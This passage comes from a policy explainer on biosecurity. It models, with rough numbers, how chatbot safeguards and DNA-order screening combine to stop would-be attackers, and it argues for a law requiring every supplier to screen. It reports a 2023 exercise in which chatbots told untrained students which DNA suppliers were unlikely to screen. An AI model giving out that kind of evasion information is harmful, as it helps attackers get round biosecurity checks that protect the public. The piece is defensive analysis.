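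A model test can also give governments and DNA companies early warning, which is why even Narayanan and Kapoor want models tested. On its own, a DNA company learns of a danger only when someone places an order and the company's database or software recognizes the sequence.

Some rough numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack:

- 40 depend on a chatbot with safeguards, which stop half of them.
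- 80 need to order DNA, and DNA checks stop 90% of those.

The safeguards alone stop 20 people, and the DNA checks alone stop 72. If the two work independently, 28% of the 80 people who get past the safeguards also get past the DNA checks, so together they stop about 78. But an expert who needs no chatbot is also more likely to manage without ordering DNA, so the combined figure would be lower.

The result for DNA checks depends heavily on how many suppliers screen. If only half did and attackers chose at random, the checks would stop 36 people instead of 72. If attackers knew which half to avoid, the checks would stop almost nobody, however good the software was. The Assembly Health Committee describes a 2023 exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and learned which suppliers were unlikely to screen. A developer can train its model to withhold those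 names, but a law that covers every supplier would make the names useless to attackers.
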